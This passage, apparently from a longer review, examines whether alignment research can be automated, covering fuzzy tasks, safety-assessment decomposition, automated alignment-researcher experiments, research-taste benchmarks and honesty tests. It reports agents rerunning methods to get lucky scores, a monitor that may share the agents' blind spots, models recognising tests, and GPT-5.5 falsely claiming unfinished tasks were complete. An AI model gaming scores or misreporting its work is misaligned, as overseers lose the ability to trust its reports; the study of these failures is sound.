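Bowkis and colleagues follow the researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on whether a result is correct. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

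Stoica and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no adequate solution specification. The lack of one is often harmless. Few people could write down rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether a model has recognised one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a narrower class, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether.

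Asking more people does not correct a systematic flaw, just as voting fails when most of a model's replies share an error. Experiments can correct one, as when physicists gave up the aether after experiments contradicted it. But for some alignment questions, the most direct experiment would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. An agent trying to make a model faster can run the model and time it. There is also a fairly clear criterion for whether a powerful model would sabotage its developers, but nobody can safely apply it, because that would mean giving the model a real opportunity for sabotage.

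### From checkable outputs to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues assume that today's agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents help to find out whether the next, more capable agent is scheming. The plan could still fail as follows:

1. Researchers cannot directly observe what the next agent would do with a chance to cause serious harm. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
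2. They divide this research into tasks that look crisp and give them to agents.
3. Each task still contains small judgement calls. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py, for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
4. Reviewers miss some of the resulting errors, so some of the research is wrong.
5. Someone combines the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Even if every piece of research is correct, the estimate can be far too confident.

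The overconfidence arises because the pieces share assumptions. If ten reassuring papers all rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, together they may provide almost no evidence.

Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent even when no pair in it is. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

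Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may have the same blind spots because they share training. Training them on reviewers' approval also means that a larger share of the remaining errors are ones reviewers miss.

This last effect is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 82 errors and miss 18. Training then removes 80 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so reviewers catch 10 and miss 10. The research has improved, but by less than reviewers would think, because the errors they catch have fallen by 88% and the errors they miss by only 44%. Training would make the research worse only if it created new subtle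 errors, which it might do because it rewards work that looks right.

### What decomposition leaves unsolved

A hard question still requires judgement after it is split into parts. One part of a safety assessment might be to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Experts may disagree about the answer even when they consider that question separately. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting helps as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. It is an open question whether people can do this in alignment research.

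Combining the answers is also harder than in most modular work. Methods such as debate usually split a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every step is true. The parts of a safety assessment, however, return probabilities, and whoever combines them has to know how their uncertainties are related. No single module's contract can include this information, because it concerns the whole set of results, as the shared placebo group did in the drug review.

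Fewer results would be easier to combine, but if an agent selects the most important papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent then tries to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone. This would give people much less to read, but accurate predictions would show only that the new studies preserve the original conclusions, including any wrong ones.

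The paper presents an argument and no experiments of its own. The argument is most persuasive for questions that nobody can answer by trying something and observing the outcome.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), unsupported claims and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model.

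The benchmarks served as the interface between the people and the agents. Each agent received a description of the unwanted behaviour, the names of three to five benchmarks, the model's starting scores and a list of rules. The agent returned a trained model and a short paper on its method, which it wrote before it saw any results. A separate program then scored the model on questions that the agents never saw.

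The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. If a model went from 40% to 85%, the agent had achieved 45 of the 60 possible points, a share of 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which gives agents a reason to improve every benchmark score. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give an overall score of 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

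For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all of the longer conversations conducted with Petri. However, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

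Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison is weak evidence about who has better ideas. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and they offered about four for each failure, while the agents produced about 150 methods. If all the ideas were equally good on average, the best of 154 would come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either. In a more informative test, they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and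 let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran a method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result, but the monitor used the same model as the agents and may have missed cheating that they would also miss.

The method also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a set of Petri tests covering all ten failures. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

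People still had to choose the failures and check that the benchmarks measured them. This mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends the same division of labour, with AI systems working on tasks that have a score to improve and people deciding which scores are worth improving.

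### Choosing between research proposals

Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the revised judgements that the researchers were highly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

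The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may have been little better than chance. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

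Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but they scored near chance at judging proposals. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. A more serious problem is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. If human judgement is systematically flawed here, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a model could score well because it has the same flaw.

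*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, publications show what researchers chose to do, which may not have been the best choice.

Part of research taste becomes measurable once someone fixes the research problem and the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Sherburn measured the computing power the models needed to match a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

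Even here, the choice of how to measure performance affects the conclusion. Leading models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency. Their performance doubled only every 14.6 months when measured by final scores, with no recent acceleration.

### Success rates at OpenAI

A task can be hard even when its criterion is clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users.

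Serving code has clearer criteria for success, since engineers can test whether it works and how fast it runs. Deciding whether an odd curve in a training run is a problem takes more judgement. The serving task may simply be harder. Its failures are also easier to see, since a crash attracts attention and an overlooked warning sign may not.

Agents also completed a larger share of shorter tasks in October than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure the models' improvement alone.

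Ordinary office work can be demanding in the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Empirical and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is cautiously optimistic about part of the problem. He distinguishes tasks that aim to improve a metric, normal science, and conceptual research. Much alignment research is empirical, and he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Fewer experiments can test conceptual research, such as an argument about how future AI systems might behave. He hopes agents can do the empirical work first and use it to improve people's ability to evaluate conceptual research.

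Researchers can test part of this plan. They can train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether a new method for inspecting models finds that goal. If the method succeeds with many hidden goals, they have reason to use it on models whose goals they do not know.

Bowkis and colleagues would reply that empirical and conceptual work are hard to separate. The inspection method's success rate is an empirical result, but someone still has to judge whether goals that researchers planted resemble goals that a model acquires on its own. The record of normal science that Carlsmith cites also includes many errors that later experiments corrected, and a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system may not get a second attempt. His optimism is therefore better justified for the inspection method than for the decision to release a model.

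### Splitting, checking or combining

Researchers could find out which stage causes the trouble by using projects that are already complete. Bowkis and colleagues suggest projects that finished after the end of a model's training data, so that the model cannot have read the answer. A team would split the project's question into parts and compare three conclusions:

- An expert who knows the field well combines correct answers to every part. If the conclusion is wrong, the split probably left something out.
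- The team combines the same correct answers. If it goes wrong where the expert did not, its difficulty is in combining.
- The team combines the agents' own answers after checking them. If only this conclusion is wrong, errors got past the checks.

Nobody has reported such a test, but the existing studies differ in which stages they leave to the models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people had split the task in advance, results were checked with benchmarks and combined with a formula, and the agents succeeded. Models do poorly on TASTE even though it requires no splitting or combining, which suggests that judging a proposal is difficult even in isolation. The evidence that combining causes trouble is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect errors from it in safety assessments, but nobody has measured how large those errors are.

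### Is this model honest?

This question can show all three difficulties. A developer might split it into five measurable parts:

| Part | Measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model lie under pressure? | Ask a factual question neutrally, ask again with a reason to lie, and compare the answers | The neutral answer may not be what the model believes, and a model that gives the same false answer twice will pass |
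| Does it admit uncertainty? | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right | Questions whose answers nobody knows |
| Do its sources support its claims? | Compare each claim in a summary with the original document | True statements that mislead because of what they omit |
| Does it report its own work accurately? | Compare its report with a log of its actions | Its reasons, which the log may not show |
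| Does it stay honest in long conversations? | Have Petri invent scenarios and judge the results | Situations that Petri does not invent, and models that recognise a test |

These tests can reveal serious faults. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. But the split leaves out whether the model intends to mislead, which many people would consider the most important part of the question. Adding a sixth part for intention would not help much, because its result would be hard to check. Baig and colleagues point out that detecting deception requires accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult.

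Combining the scores takes another judgement, even if every score is correct. Suppose model A scores 98%, 98% and 50% on the first three tests, and model B scores 80% on each. Model A is more honest by the ordinary average (82% against 80%), but model B is more honest by the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used (80% against 78%). Neither formula is wrong, so the developer has to decide how much one serious weakness matters.

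Deciding whether a model is honest enough is easier for a particular use. If the drug-review team wants a model to extract figures from trial reports, the third test matters most, and the team can run that test on reports whose figures it has already checked. But if a company wants a model to assess its successor, none of the five tests puts the model in that position, and the company cannot safely release the successor just to check the assessment.
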